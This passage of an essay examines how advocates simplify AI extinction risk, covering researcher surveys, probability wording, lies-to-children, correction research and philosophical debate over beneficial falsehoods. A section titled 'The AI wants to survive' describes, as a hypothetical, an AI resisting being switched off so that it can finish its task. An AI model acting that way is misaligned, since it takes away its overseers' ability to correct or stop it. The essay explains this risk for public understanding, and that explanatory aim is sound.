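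Other retellings have made researchers seem less worried than they were. IFLScience described the 5% median from 2023 as a mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the mean on the general question was 16.2%, higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Grace also warns against reading the median as "about 5% of people expect extremely bad outcomes".

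### Whether later surveys support the gist

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 and 2024, inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the 2023 results. AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 answers until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes them in detail.

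| Answers collected | Respondents | Median on the general question | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | Nearly half, for "extremely bad" outcomes |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 38% to 51%, depending on the question |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 51%, across three versions of the extinction question |

In 2022, Harris's "half" depended on choosing the question about control. By 2024, the general question also had a median of 10%, and 26% of respondents across the three versions put the risk at 25% or more. The later results therefore support his number better than the survey he took it from does.

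Only 10% of the people invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Worried people may also be more likely to take part. Grace checked for this in the 2023 data by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that people with a strong interest in the subject weren't producing the figure, though it doesn't show what non-respondents think.

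The numbers may also be unreliable. The FAQ mentions an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than under the usual method. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. She adds that someone who meant one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 10%. These replies are reasonable, but they don't settle whether the researchers would stand by 10% if pressed. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, told Scientific American that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. If so, respondents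 may have had different disasters in mind.

Whether Harris's sentence passes the decision test depends on what the listener is deciding. A voter might hear it and decide that governments should treat AI as a possible catastrophe. She would probably not change her mind if she later learned that the question included permanent disempowerment and that the figure came from researchers who chose to answer a survey. A donor choosing between underground shelters and research on keeping AI under human control might well change his mind, because a shelter is little use against disempowerment. Grace herself says that simplifying the results to "risk of extinction" can be misleading. Some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments, and she thinks they may have put little of their probability on literal extinction.

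In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers preferred a slower pace of AI development, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one, though listeners might also assume that half want it to slow down. Other risks worry researchers more than catastrophe does. Portfolio reports that 83% had substantial or extreme concern about the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

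The overall message that many AI researchers take an AI catastrophe seriously is well supported, but the claim that half of them see at least a 10% chance of everyone dying is not, because nobody asked them that. Harris could have avoided the problem without losing his audience. AI Impacts' own short summary of the 2023 results uses the phrase "human extinction or similar", which adds only two words. An advocate today could say, "About half the AI researchers who answered a big survey saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad."

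### Replacing numbers with words

BroBible's headline simplified Harris's claim further by dropping the 10%, leaving only that researchers believe AI "could" cause extinction. Advocates often drop the number too, because words are easier to say than a percentage and sound less like a calculation.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives such words numerical definitions: "very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por showed volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities they conveyed. The volunteers' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They tended to put "very likely" well below 90% and "very unlikely" well above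 10%.

Some volunteers could look up the definitions in a table, but this did little to correct their interpretations. Others saw the numerical range printed next to the word in each sentence. Their answers were closer to the IPCC's meaning and to one another's, though many still fell outside the printed range. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 when they repeated the study in 24 countries and 17 languages. This suggests that writers should put the number in the sentence itself rather than rely on readers to look up a definition.

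Word choice still matters when a number is added. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999) that people were far more willing to recommend a treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help than when its success was "quite uncertain". Participants took the two phrases to mean about the same probability, but the first drew attention to success and the second to failure.

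The same choice arises for an advocate who puts the chance of extinction at 10%. One question in AI Impacts' first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), labeled anything from 0% to 20% "quite unlikely". She could accurately call extinction either "quite unlikely, perhaps one chance in ten" or "a serious risk, perhaps one chance in ten". If fuzzy-trace theory is right, many listeners will forget the number and remember either "quite unlikely" or "a serious risk", and the two phrases could lead them to vote in opposite ways.

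## False explanations for beginners, and whether the public ever gets the correction

Rounding a number or dropping a condition changes a message only slightly, but teachers simplify much more than that. They tell children that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Physicists have known for about a century that this is false, yet hardly anyone thinks worse of teachers for saying it. An advocate who says something equally false about AI could argue that she should be excused too, because the public are beginners and her message is only their first lesson.

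*The Science of Discworld* (1999), a popular science book by the novelist Terry Pratchett, the mathematician Ian Stewart and the biologist Jack Cohen, calls such falsehoods lies-to-children. *Telling Lies to Children* (Kastens and Chayes, 2011) quotes the book's definition of the term as a false statement that "leads the child's mind towards a more accurate explanation", which the child can appreciate only after hearing the false one. In another passage from the book, quoted in the Discworld & Terry Pratchett Wiki's *Lies-To-Children*, pupils who have learned the false version are told that they needed it "so that now we can tell you why it isn't exactly true".

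The usual example is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons move in circular orbits. Scientists replaced it in the 1920s, but according to Scientific American's *Why It's Okay to Teach Wrong Ideas in Physics*, it is still the most common picture of the atom and appears on T-shirts and in television comedies. So even in the standard case, many people seem never to get the correction. Missing it does them little harm, because hardly anyone outside science and engineering makes a decision that depends on how electrons behave.

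### Whether "lie" is the right word

Kim Kastens, an Earth science educator, wrote *Telling Lies to Children* with her 15-year-old daughter, Dana Chayes. One reader, Charles Carrigan, objected to the title. He argued that approximations are attempts to understand, not to deceive, and that people who already distrust science will take the word "lie" literally. The physicist Chad Orzel also distinguishes simplifying from ordinary lying. His example of an ordinary lie is a student's false claim about homework, while a lie-to-children is a simplified story for people who aren't ready for the full picture.

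Kastens (2011), in *But should we call them "lies"?*, replied that the word "lies" is on "shaky ground" if a lie requires an intent to deceive. She kept using it because it made her more careful. While helping a class of 13-year-olds with a worksheet about streams, she told them that "velocity means speed", which is wrong because velocity includes direction. She sensed a problem as she wrote it on the board, and later realised that she could have used "speed" in the question without defining anything.

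Gaszczyk and Krogulska argue that a teacher who presents Bohr's atom for his pupils' benefit is insincere but isn't lying. They reject the defence that he silently means "according to the Bohr model", which would clear him completely, because his pupils can't hear this hedge. A pupil who asks "How do you know that?" assumes that the teacher believes what he said.

To find out what ordinary people think, Gaszczyk and Krogulska wrote four stories about teachers at a summer camp, each of whom knowingly gives a false explanation. Half the participants read that the teacher wanted to keep things understandable, and the other half that the teacher wanted to deceive the pupils. In the first experiment, 120 people judged the stories about the atom and evolution. In the second, 119 judged the stories about the solar system and the laws of motion.

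| What the teacher tells the pupils | Called it lying when the teacher meant well | Called it lying when the teacher meant to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons travel in circular orbits | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| Humans descended from apes | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Planets travel in circles around the sun | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| Newton's laws describe motion | 36.7% | 78.0% |

Participants were clearly less likely to say that a teacher was lying if the teacher meant well, but between a third and just over half still said so. The true share could be higher. In the first experiment, about a third of those who read about a well-meaning teacher did not accept that the teacher knew the explanation was false, and the researchers kept their answers in the analysis. They report similar main effects when those answers are excluded.

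Participants judged the solar system teacher most harshly. Gaszczyk and Krogulska suggest that they may have thought he could easily have said "elliptical" instead of "circular". If so, people are less willing to excuse a false explanation when a true one would have been just as short. They might also be less willing to excuse an advocate who, like Harris, could have fixed a sentence by adding two words.

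A third experiment, with 179 people, included a version of the atom and motion stories that left out the teacher's motive. Participants rated their agreement that the teacher was lying from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The average was 2.88 when the teacher meant to deceive, 4.08 when the teacher meant well, and 4.29 when the story gave no motive. The last two figures do not differ significantly, so people seem to assume that a teacher means well unless they hear otherwise. They need not assume the same of a campaigner, and the readers who took Hubinger's post for marketing did not assume it of him.

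### What excuses the teacher

Walsh and Currie (2015), in *Caricatures, Myths, and White Lies*, argue that teaching philosophy requires white lies, though they want teachers to keep some respect for the historical facts. Good intentions can't be the whole excuse, because plenty of people deceive others with good intentions. A teacher who explains Bohr's atom can also point to four features of a school:

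- the false explanation leads towards the true one
- the setting tells pupils that they are getting a simplified version
- a correction is on the timetable
- pupils do nothing serious with the false version before the correction comes

Kastens and Chayes offer a good test of whether a simplification leads towards the truth, which is to imagine what the next teacher will have to say. A child who has learned that the moon causes the tides only needs to hear that the sun contributes as well. But Chayes's teacher told her class of seven-year-olds that you can't subtract a larger number from a smaller one, and a later teacher had to take it back. Kastens and Chayes conclude that it is better to leave things out than to say untrue things. They also want the teacher to know exactly where she departs from the truth and to have a plan for the steps that follow.

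A simplified explanation can be useful to beginners, but it needs a careful follow-up. McKagan, Perkins and Wieman, in *Should we teach the Bohr model?*, looked at how students described atoms in the final exams of university physics courses that taught both Bohr's model and Erwin Schrödinger's more accurate one. When the course did not do enough to connect the two, many students still described a Bohr-like atom. The researchers then revised the course to link the models more closely. Gaszczyk and Krogulska cite the team's later paper, *Why we should teach the Bohr model and how to teach it* (2007), as evidence that starting with a simple false theory can help students understand a better one. That is encouraging for teachers, but even with lectures and an exam, hearing the accurate version wasn't enough for many of these physics students.

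The setting matters because pupils can tell from it that they are getting a simplified version. A nine-year-old knows that older children down the corridor learn harder things. Kastens recommends telling pupils explicitly, "This isn't the whole story, but here's a way to start thinking about it". Another of her readers, Glenn Dolphin, would tell pupils that all science consists of simplified models, which are wrong by definition and worth keeping only while they are useful. He says that nobody has then lied to them, "because they are in on it".

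The last feature, that pupils don't act on the false version, is easy to overlook because school rarely tests it. An Earth science lecturer who commented on Kastens and Chayes's post found that nearly all his new students thought a car was safe in a thunderstorm because of its rubber tyres. In fact, the metal body protects the passengers. Someone who believes in the tyres will rightly stay in the car, but might also trust rubber boots to protect them in an open field, which would be dangerous.

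### Whether a campaign has the same excuse

An advocate's simplification can lead people towards the truth if the next speaker can add to it without having to correct it. "AI could kill us" passes this test, because the next speaker can agree and say how likely they think it is. If the advocate thinks the chance is 10%, "AI will kill us" fails, because the next speaker has to start with "actually, probably not".

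Campaigns do worse than schools on setting, because television viewers aren't grouped by level and can't tell whether they are hearing a beginner's version or the one the advocate would give a colleague. They may also apply a confident statement more broadly than a specialist would. *Generics in science communication* found that laypeople thought the conclusions of scientific studies applied more widely than experts did, and rated them as more credible and more important, although most of the laypeople had university degrees. An advocate can use Kastens's remedy and take a few seconds to say that she is simplifying, but an editor may cut the remark.

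A public campaign has no timetable for correcting its simplifications. Its audience may hear the message only once, and no one is responsible for teaching them the next part. The Discworld wiki lists some relatives of lies-to-children that seem closer to this situation, because no one promises to tell the truth later. "Lies-to-bosses" tell people as much as they need to know, and "lies-to-patients" assume that people won't worry about what they don't know.

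The biggest difference from teaching is that an advocate wants her audience to sign, donate or vote now, whereas pupils make serious decisions years after the lesson. She could reply that in an emergency nobody expects someone shouting "fire" to explain combustion. That is fair if the shout is true, or if the listeners would do the same after hearing everything she believes. But this is the decision test for gist accuracy, which doesn't rely on a later lesson. If the correction may never come, her message has to pass that test on its own. Maxime Lepoutre's educational falsehoods, which leave the audience better informed overall, are a separate defence because they don't need a later lesson either.

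### How well late corrections work

Even if the advocate returns with a correction and the same people hear it, the correction may not fully work. Psychologists have found that a false claim can keep affecting how people remember, reason and decide after someone has explicitly retracted it. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* calls this the continued influence effect.

Researchers can measure how much a correction helped by comparing people who heard a false claim and its correction with people who heard only the claim. Even a correction that helps a lot can leave some harm, which researchers can measure by comparing the corrected group with people who never heard the claim.

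Chan and Albarracin (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, combined 205 results from 74 reports, covering 60,861 people, and concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science did not work on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, dispute this. They quote the average effect as 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26, which includes zero.

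Data Colada, a blog about research methods, illustrates the problem with the example of a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. You could count the five pounds lost as a success or the five remaining as a failure, but if you average +5 and −5, you get zero and conclude that the diet did nothing. The blog argues that the meta-analysis made this mistake by mixing studies of what corrections achieve with studies of what they fail to achieve. Chan and Albarracin (2025) reply that they combined several kinds of study, including studies of continued influence, to judge how well debunking works. The critics seem to have the better argument, since a study of the false belief that remains after a correction can't show that the correction did nothing.

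Time may be a bigger problem. The second experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* varied whether about 600 people saw a false claim, whether they saw a correction, and whether they answered questions immediately or after a delay. It measured how far their answers relied on the false claim. With no delay, the correction accounted for 49% of the variation left after setting aside the other factors (a partial eta squared of 0.49). After the delay, it accounted for only 7%. The effect of the false claim also fell, from 43% to 15%, so people had partly forgotten both.

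Corrections sometimes work better than this. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which people read something bad about a person and then a retraction. In one experiment, the accusation still had a small effect on their opinion of the person after the retraction. The researchers detected no such effect in the other two, and pooling all three gave no conclusive evidence either way.

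These studies are an imperfect match for lies-to-children because their participants were told that a claim was false, whereas a teacher builds on the false version and explains why it was useful. People may accept the teacher's kind of correction more easily, but an advocate can't count on delivering it herself. Schoolchildren get the next version from a teacher's friendly colleague, but the public may first hear it from a political opponent, who presents the difference between the two versions as proof that the advocate lied.

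### Whether easy explanations make people feel they know enough

Adults, unlike school pupils, can skip a later lesson that corrects the first, and an easy first lesson might make that more tempting. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment in which non-experts read arguments about medical questions, written either with many technical terms or with those terms put into familiar words. The questions were equally complicated in both versions, but people who read the easy version agreed with the claims more, were more confident in their own judgement, and felt less need to ask an expert.

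In *When science becomes too easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) tested the same idea with real journalism. Fradera (2017) describes the design in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*. The researchers gave 73 German adults (average age 34) a booklet of four scenarios. In each, a friend with a health problem wanted to know whether a claim was true, for example that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. A published article on the subject followed, word for word but without its source. Two of the articles came from outlets for specialists and two from the popular press, including the tabloid *Bild*.

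Participants found both kinds of article credible. But after reading the popular ones, they agreed more with the claim, felt more confident that they understood the subject, and were less likely to say they needed an expert. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes the researchers' explanation that readers may feel they have "already obtained a fairly complete picture of the issue at hand".

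Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* questioned the study's findings, citing the small sample, the moderate effect and psychology's poor record of replication. Tabloid articles also differ from specialist digests in ways other than difficulty, so the study alone can't show that easiness caused the effect.

Later work has partly answered these doubts. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) made two animated videos about each of four psychology studies. One used the published summary, including its jargon, and the other used a plain-language summary. Each of 179 students watched four videos of one kind, about two minutes long, and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

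| Average rating | Plain videos | Technical videos | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 | Yes |
| I can judge whether the study is true | 3.52 | 3.11 | Yes |
| I can decide without more information | 3.14 | 2.92 | No |
| I would look for more, such as another video or the full paper | 4.18 | 4.02 | No |

The plain videos made people more trusting and more confident, but not significantly more willing to do without further information, which weakens the worry that simple messages stop people from learning more. About half the students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute film explaining the easiness effect and how to resist it, but the film made no difference to their answers. Salzmann and colleagues report that warning labels on false but plausible texts worked somewhat better in another study. The labels made readers more sceptical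 and keener to consult an expert, though easy texts remained more persuasive than difficult ones.

The effect isn't universal. Salzmann and colleagues mention studies in which references and details of method made a text more credible, and one in which easy texts had an advantage only when they agreed with readers' existing beliefs. If that last finding carries over to AI, a simple warning would produce the most overconfidence among people who were already afraid, and they may also be the most likely to spread the warning.

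An overconfident convert who thinks he understands AI risk after one video may repeat the argument with mistakes of his own, or abandon it when a sceptic asks a question the video didn't cover. Fradera thinks that accessible science is too valuable to give up and that writers should tell readers about its limits. That seems right, although the film's failure suggests that a general warning about simple explanations will achieve less than saying what a particular explanation leaves out.

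### Supplements, books and courses

The best defense of the advocate is that she can provide the second lesson herself. Schneider advised scientists to write at several lengths, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an online supplement. An advocate with less time can link to a fuller explanation under her video. AI is also constantly in the news, so people who miss the correction this month may come across it later. And the correction doesn't have to reach everyone equally, because it matters most for people who make the decisions, such as a legislator whose staff read the long version before he votes on a bill.

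The strength of this reply depends on how many people go on to the longer material. The students in Salzmann's experiment rated their likelihood of looking further at 4.09 out of 7 on average, near the middle of the scale. In an earlier study that she and her colleagues cite, plain-language summaries made people more interested in reading the full research than technical ones did. But these are statements of intention, and it takes no effort to say that you would read a paper.

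On the generous assumptions that each of the 110 million views of Coxon's resignation post came from a different person, and that one in a hundred of those people went on to read a careful account of the risk, about 109 million people would still not have read one. An advocate can measure this for her own video by comparing the number of people who watch it with the number who open the link to the careful account. If almost nobody opens the link, she should stop treating that account as part of her message.

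The longer material should also repeat the slogan, say what is wrong with it and explain why the advocate used it anyway. If the Bohr courses are a guide, a supplement that gives the accurate version without correcting the simple one will leave many readers believing the simple one. An advocate who would be embarrassed to write such a correction probably shouldn't use the slogan.

Linking to a fuller explanation excuses an omission much better than it excuses a falsehood. The advocate knows in advance that most of her audience will never follow the link. If she told them "AI could kill us", they know something true but incomplete, whereas if she gave them a false explanation, they are left with the falsehood.

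### "The AI wants to survive"

An advocate might explain why a future system could be hard to control by saying, "The AI wants to survive, so it will stop us from switching it off." Listeners understand this immediately because they want to survive too.

The fuller explanation doesn't assume a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off, so if it plans well enough, it has a reason to prevent that, even if it doesn't value its own existence. A still fuller explanation would add that this applies only to systems that pursue goals persistently and can plan around people, and that training might strengthen or weaken the tendency.

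Both explanations predict that an AI might resist being switched off, so the simple one does lead towards the truth, but their predictions differ on other questions.

| Question | "It wants to survive" | "It can't finish its task if it is off" |
|---|---|---|
| Would it resist being switched off? | Yes | Yes, if that would get in the way of the task |
| Would it let another system replace it? | Probably not | Perhaps, if the other system would finish the task |
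| Would removing its survival instinct make it safe? | Yes | No, because it may not have one |
| Would switching it off be cruel? | Perhaps | This explanation gives no reason to think so |

A voter deciding whether companies should have to build an off switch that the AI can't disable would reach the same decision on either explanation. But a legislator who believed the simple version could draft a law against training AI to value its own survival, and the law would not cover a system that resisted shutdown only in order to finish its work. Some listeners might also feel sorry for the machine and object to switching it off. Pratchett, quoted in Willison (2024), warned that the metaphors through which most people get their science "bite us in the bum if we think they're the same as the truth".

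The advocate could instead say, "It can't do its job if you turn it off, so it may try to stop you." That takes about as long to say and is no harder to follow. It omits the doubts about whether future systems will pursue goals this way, but the word "may" allows for them, so someone can explain them later without retracting anything.

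## The case for and against beneficial falsehoods told by experts

A teacher can excuse a false explanation by promising a better one later. Some philosophers go further and defend falsehoods that the speaker never plans to correct, because they think people are better off believing them. This defence is more than two thousand years old, and an advocate who tells the public "AI will kill us" while believing the chance is 10% could use it.

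### Plato, Sidgwick and Bok

In Plato's *Republic* (414b–415d), Socrates proposes a "noble lie" that he wants everyone in his ideal city to believe, if possible even the rulers. The story says that the citizens all grew inside the earth, so the land is their mother and their fellow citizens are their siblings. It also says that a god mixed gold into the people fit to rule, silver into the soldiers who help them, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Socrates hopes the story will make the citizens care for the city and for one another. His companion Glaucon doubts that the first generation would believe it, but thinks their descendants might. People now use "noble lie" for any falsehood told to the public by someone who believes it is for the public's good.

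In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, and that some acts might therefore be right only if they stay secret. For example, a doctor's lie might comfort a dying patient, but if everyone knew that doctors told such lies, no patient could take comfort from good news. Sidgwick accepted that people who hold this view should keep the view itself fairly quiet too. Philosophers call this esoteric morality. Bernard Williams mocked it as "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors who decided what was good for the people they ruled.

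Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) offers a test that Sidgwick's secret acts would fail. Someone tempted to lie should look for an honest alternative, weigh the moral reasons on each side, and then ask whether she could defend the lie in front of reasonable people, including those she means to deceive. The test doesn't require her to warn them about the particular lie. For instance, a town can openly debate and approve unmarked police cars without telling drivers which cars they are.

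Bok wants governments to get the public's consent in advance for any lies they tell it. Samuel Director, in *Public Health Officials Should Almost Always Tell the Truth* (2023), rejects this as a strict requirement. He argues that a government that had lost its citizens' trust would never get their consent, even for a lie that would save them in an emergency.

### Why Stephen John thinks scientists need not be sincere

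The modern debate is mostly about scientists. In 2018 the philosopher Stephen John argued in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He used climate science as his example, and his argument has four steps.

John starts from the fact that people learn science largely from institutions such as the IPCC. According to *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor, 2023), he thinks that anyone who believes such an institution assumes first that its claims meet scientific standards, and second that claims meeting those standards deserve belief. Climate deniers usually dispute the first assumption, since they think politics or money explains what the IPCC publishes. With astrology, most people dispute the second, because an astrologer may follow the rules of astrology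 perfectly without giving anyone a reason to believe the horoscope.

John then points out that neither assumption is about what the speaker privately believes. On this view, sincerity isn't what makes scientific testimony worth believing. A spokesperson who doubts a panel's conclusion can still properly announce it, and a scientist who feels sure of an unreviewed result should keep it to herself for now.

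The next step is that openness about how scientists really work can make lay people reject sound conclusions. Lay people judge whether scientists are meeting their standards, but many have a mistaken idea of how good science works. For example, they may think dogmatism is always bad, although a new theory often needs stubborn defenders until enough evidence comes in. In 2009, someone made public climate scientists' emails, one of which mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". Moore (2018) notes in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* that many lay readers took the emails as proof of fraud, although a closer look found nothing like it.

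Finally, John argues that admitting uncertainty can do similar damage, because the public may mistake it for incompetence and politicians may use it as a reason to wait. He thinks scientists should instead say what will get people to accept the truths they need, which he calls "well-leading" as opposed to misleading. He imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf attacking the sheep and shouts that there is a pack. The townsfolk overestimate the number of wolves but correctly believe that the sheep are in danger.

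According to Figdor, John still treats honesty as the default and forbids "wishful speaking", which means making poorly established claims to achieve a practical goal. *An ethical obligation to ignore the unreliable* (2019) reports his view that the wishful speaker wrongs listeners by secretly relying on values they don't accept.

Figdor, a philosopher and former news journalist, replies that the shepherd is no better than a wishful speaker. He wants to save the sheep, and the true belief is only his way of getting the townsfolk to come. She seems right. The townsfolk might also have chosen differently if they had known there was only one wolf, such as by sending two people and leaving the rest to guard their own animals.

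Figdor also thinks John leaves out a third assumption, that people should rank scientific institutions above the others competing for their belief. Scientists could once take that ranking for granted, but they now compete with cable channels and social media. She sees openness as a way for them to regain lost respect. Kelsall (2020), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, objects on different grounds, arguing that experts' positions of public trust give them strong duties of honesty whether or not a lie would preserve that trust.

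Moore concedes that well-leading is common. He quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says his colleagues discuss all their doubts about free trade in seminars but hide them in public to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians". But well-leading fails if the audience discovers it, and it only works on people who already trust the speaker. So it can't help an expert whom the public distrusts, which was the problem John started with.

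Moore argues more convincingly that lay people rarely judge experts alone. After the email affair, a committee of MPs investigated on the public's behalf. During the AIDS crisis, many people relied on the activist group ACT UP to learn enough about drug trials to criticise them. A voter doesn't have to understand how scientists work if someone she trusts has looked closely and reported back.

### The ozone "hole" and the united panel

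In *Educational Falsehoods*, Lepoutre (2025) builds on John's argument and tries to explain how a falsehood could teach people something. He means cases where an expert could easily be more accurate, chooses not to be, and lets the audience take the result as true. He excludes honest mistakes, unavoidable approximations and simplifications that the speaker labels as such.

He thinks such falsehoods can teach in three ways. First, they can simplify. A chart that gives the whole Earth one colour for each period is wrong about many regions, since some have cooled, but it makes the rise in average temperature easy to see. Second, they can exaggerate a feature that people would otherwise miss. Third, they can make something strange feel familiar. The greenhouse metaphor helps people understand that the atmosphere traps heat, though it also makes the warming seem faster than it is.

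In 1985, scientists reported that the ozone layer, which protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, had become especially thin over Antarctica. Some ozone remained there, so a referee objected to the word "hole" in the title of an early paper, and its authors changed it to "decrease". But "hole" caught on. NASA's satellite pictures helped by showing a wide range of measurements in a single colour, which made a gradual thinning look like a patch with a sharp edge. People also already knew the idea of a hole in a shield from *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. Governments soon sped up their phase-out of the chemicals responsible.

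The ozone "hole" is an attractive example, but it gives little support to deception. Lepoutre admits that the history is ambiguous. Atmospheric scientists knew the word was a metaphor and often put it in quotation marks, and the public lost sight of this only later. The word also passes the decision test for gist accuracy, because a voter who wanted to ban the chemicals because of a hole would still want to ban them after learning that it was a severe thinning of the ozone layer.

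His other main case is harder to excuse. Suppose most members of a scientific panel expect the sea to rise by about the same amount, while one expects a far higher or lower figure. The dissenter agrees to keep quiet, and the panel announces the common estimate as its position. Nobody has asserted anything false, but the public will think the members agree more than they do. Lepoutre accepts that this is often deceptive, but defends it because many people take any disagreement as a sign of bad science. If they heard about the dissenter, they might dismiss the whole panel and miss the important truth that strong evidence supports its estimate.

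Whether that is a good trade depends on who is listening. Leaving out one outlier does little harm to someone deciding whether to believe in climate change at all, but it may do great harm to an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall, especially if the outlier was the high estimate. The panel could tell the engineer separately, but a public statement reaches both people.

### Lepoutre's conditions

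Lepoutre would allow an educational falsehood only under several conditions.

**It must teach more than it hides.** He weighs the two by asking which truths explain more. The ozone layer's severe depletion helps to explain higher rates of skin cancer and lower production of plankton. The fact that the depletion is a thinning and not a literal hole explains neither. He admits that such judgements are difficult, but researchers and teachers make them whenever they decide what is worth studying or teaching.

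**No honest message would teach the same thing.** He thinks this is most likely when the subject is complex, the decision is urgent, the public knows little or has been misinformed, and influential people are spreading confusion. Scientists should explain why they disagree if there is time and journalists are willing to help.

**Someone else must be able to check.** Lepoutre suggests including people with varied values on the expert panels, so that scientists don't judge all this alone. A committee of policy advisers, or of randomly chosen citizens with some training, could also compare a panel's findings with its public statements and expose falsehoods that serve no good purpose.

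He calls these suggestions tentative, and the committee might be hard to run. Its members would have to keep the falsehood secret, because a single leak to the public would undo it.

### What deception costs the people deceived

Even a falsehood that meets these conditions may wrong the people who believe it. Lepoutre considers three ways deception can harm their autonomy, or ability to run their own lives. It can stop them from reasoning well about what to believe, lead them to choose badly by their own standards, and make them tools for someone else's purposes.

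Lepoutre thinks educational falsehoods mostly avoid the last two problems. A person who comes to see that climate change is real can choose how to act on it, whether by cutting her emissions or supporting large-scale engineering. If the falsehood helps her pursue her own goals, she isn't a mere tool. Lepoutre adds that a patient could reasonably agree in advance to let a doctor tell him something false if believing it would help him make a better-informed decision. But he concedes the remaining problem, that the falsehood still changes what people believe without letting them examine the real reasons.

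Experts who lie also risk losing the public's trust if they are caught. Lepoutre argues that people care why someone deceived them. A friend who lies to arrange your surprise party damages your trust less than one who lies to steal your savings. He also points out that truthfully telling people that scientists disagree can reduce trust. Both points are reasonable, though in a hostile climate the public will first hear the scientists' motives for lying from their opponents.

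He is less convincing when he takes comfort from surveys showing that trust in science remains high even though panels already mask their disagreements. Most people have presumably never heard of the practice, so the surveys can't show how they would react to learning about it.

### Fauci and the masks

Critics of noble lies usually cite Anthony Fauci's advice on masks. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, played down how well masks worked. Lepoutre reports that he later explained this as partly an attempt to save masks for health workers. It is less clear that he was lying at the time. He also described masks as "not really effective in keeping out virus" in an email that became public in 2021, so he may have believed at least some of what he said.

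Lepoutre quotes two critics who conclude from Fauci's conduct that scientists should never lie. The doctor Vinay Prasad, in an article about Fauci's changing estimates for herd immunity, wrote that scientists must "always and only and indefatigably" tell the truth. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk wrote that they should refrain from "noble lies; all lies, really". Both argue that people will stop believing scientists who are caught lying. Pamuk wants scientists to publish their disagreements and let citizens debate them.

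Lepoutre also thinks Fauci was wrong, but he doesn't think this discredits every falsehood. By giving false advice, Fauci left people worse informed about their own safety and used them to protect a supply of masks for others. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid infection would have chosen badly because of the advice.

Director reaches a stricter conclusion by starting from the ethics of lying to a friend. Most people would allow a lie that spares a friend real harm when nothing honest would work as well. He demands more of officials, who have more power than friends and less claim to be trusted. They may lie only if they have good reason to be highly confident that:

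- the potential harm to the public is very high
- the lie would do enough good overall
- it would prevent the harm
- it would work substantially better than any acceptable honest method

Director thinks there is compelling evidence that officials lied about masks, and he argues that the lie failed this test. To pass it, officials would have had to predict how shoppers would react, whether hospitals would run out of masks and what harm the lie would do in the long term, and expertise in disease covers only part of that. They also had honest alternatives, such as reserving masks for medical workers by law and telling everyone else to make their own from cloth.

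Director also worries about who will use a permission to lie once it exists. In 1918, Philadelphia's chief health official feared that restrictions would cause panic, so he let a huge parade to raise money for the war go ahead despite warnings about influenza. The parade spread the disease, and many people died. Director concludes that people should support only rules about lying that they would be happy for their political enemies to use on them.

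But he is inclined to accept that, under his test, officials need less confidence that a lie will work if it might prevent an extinction-level catastrophe. A lie with a one-in-ten chance of preventing human extinction could be permissible, even though the same odds wouldn't justify a lie to prevent a minor harm.

### Whether the defence covers warnings about AI

Lepoutre's examples come mainly from climate and ozone science. He doesn't apply his conditions to AI, so the judgements that follow are not his. Two falsehoods told by the invented advocate with a 10% credence make useful test cases: "AI will kill us" and "scientists agree that AI threatens our survival". The second hides a disagreement, as the sea-level panel did.

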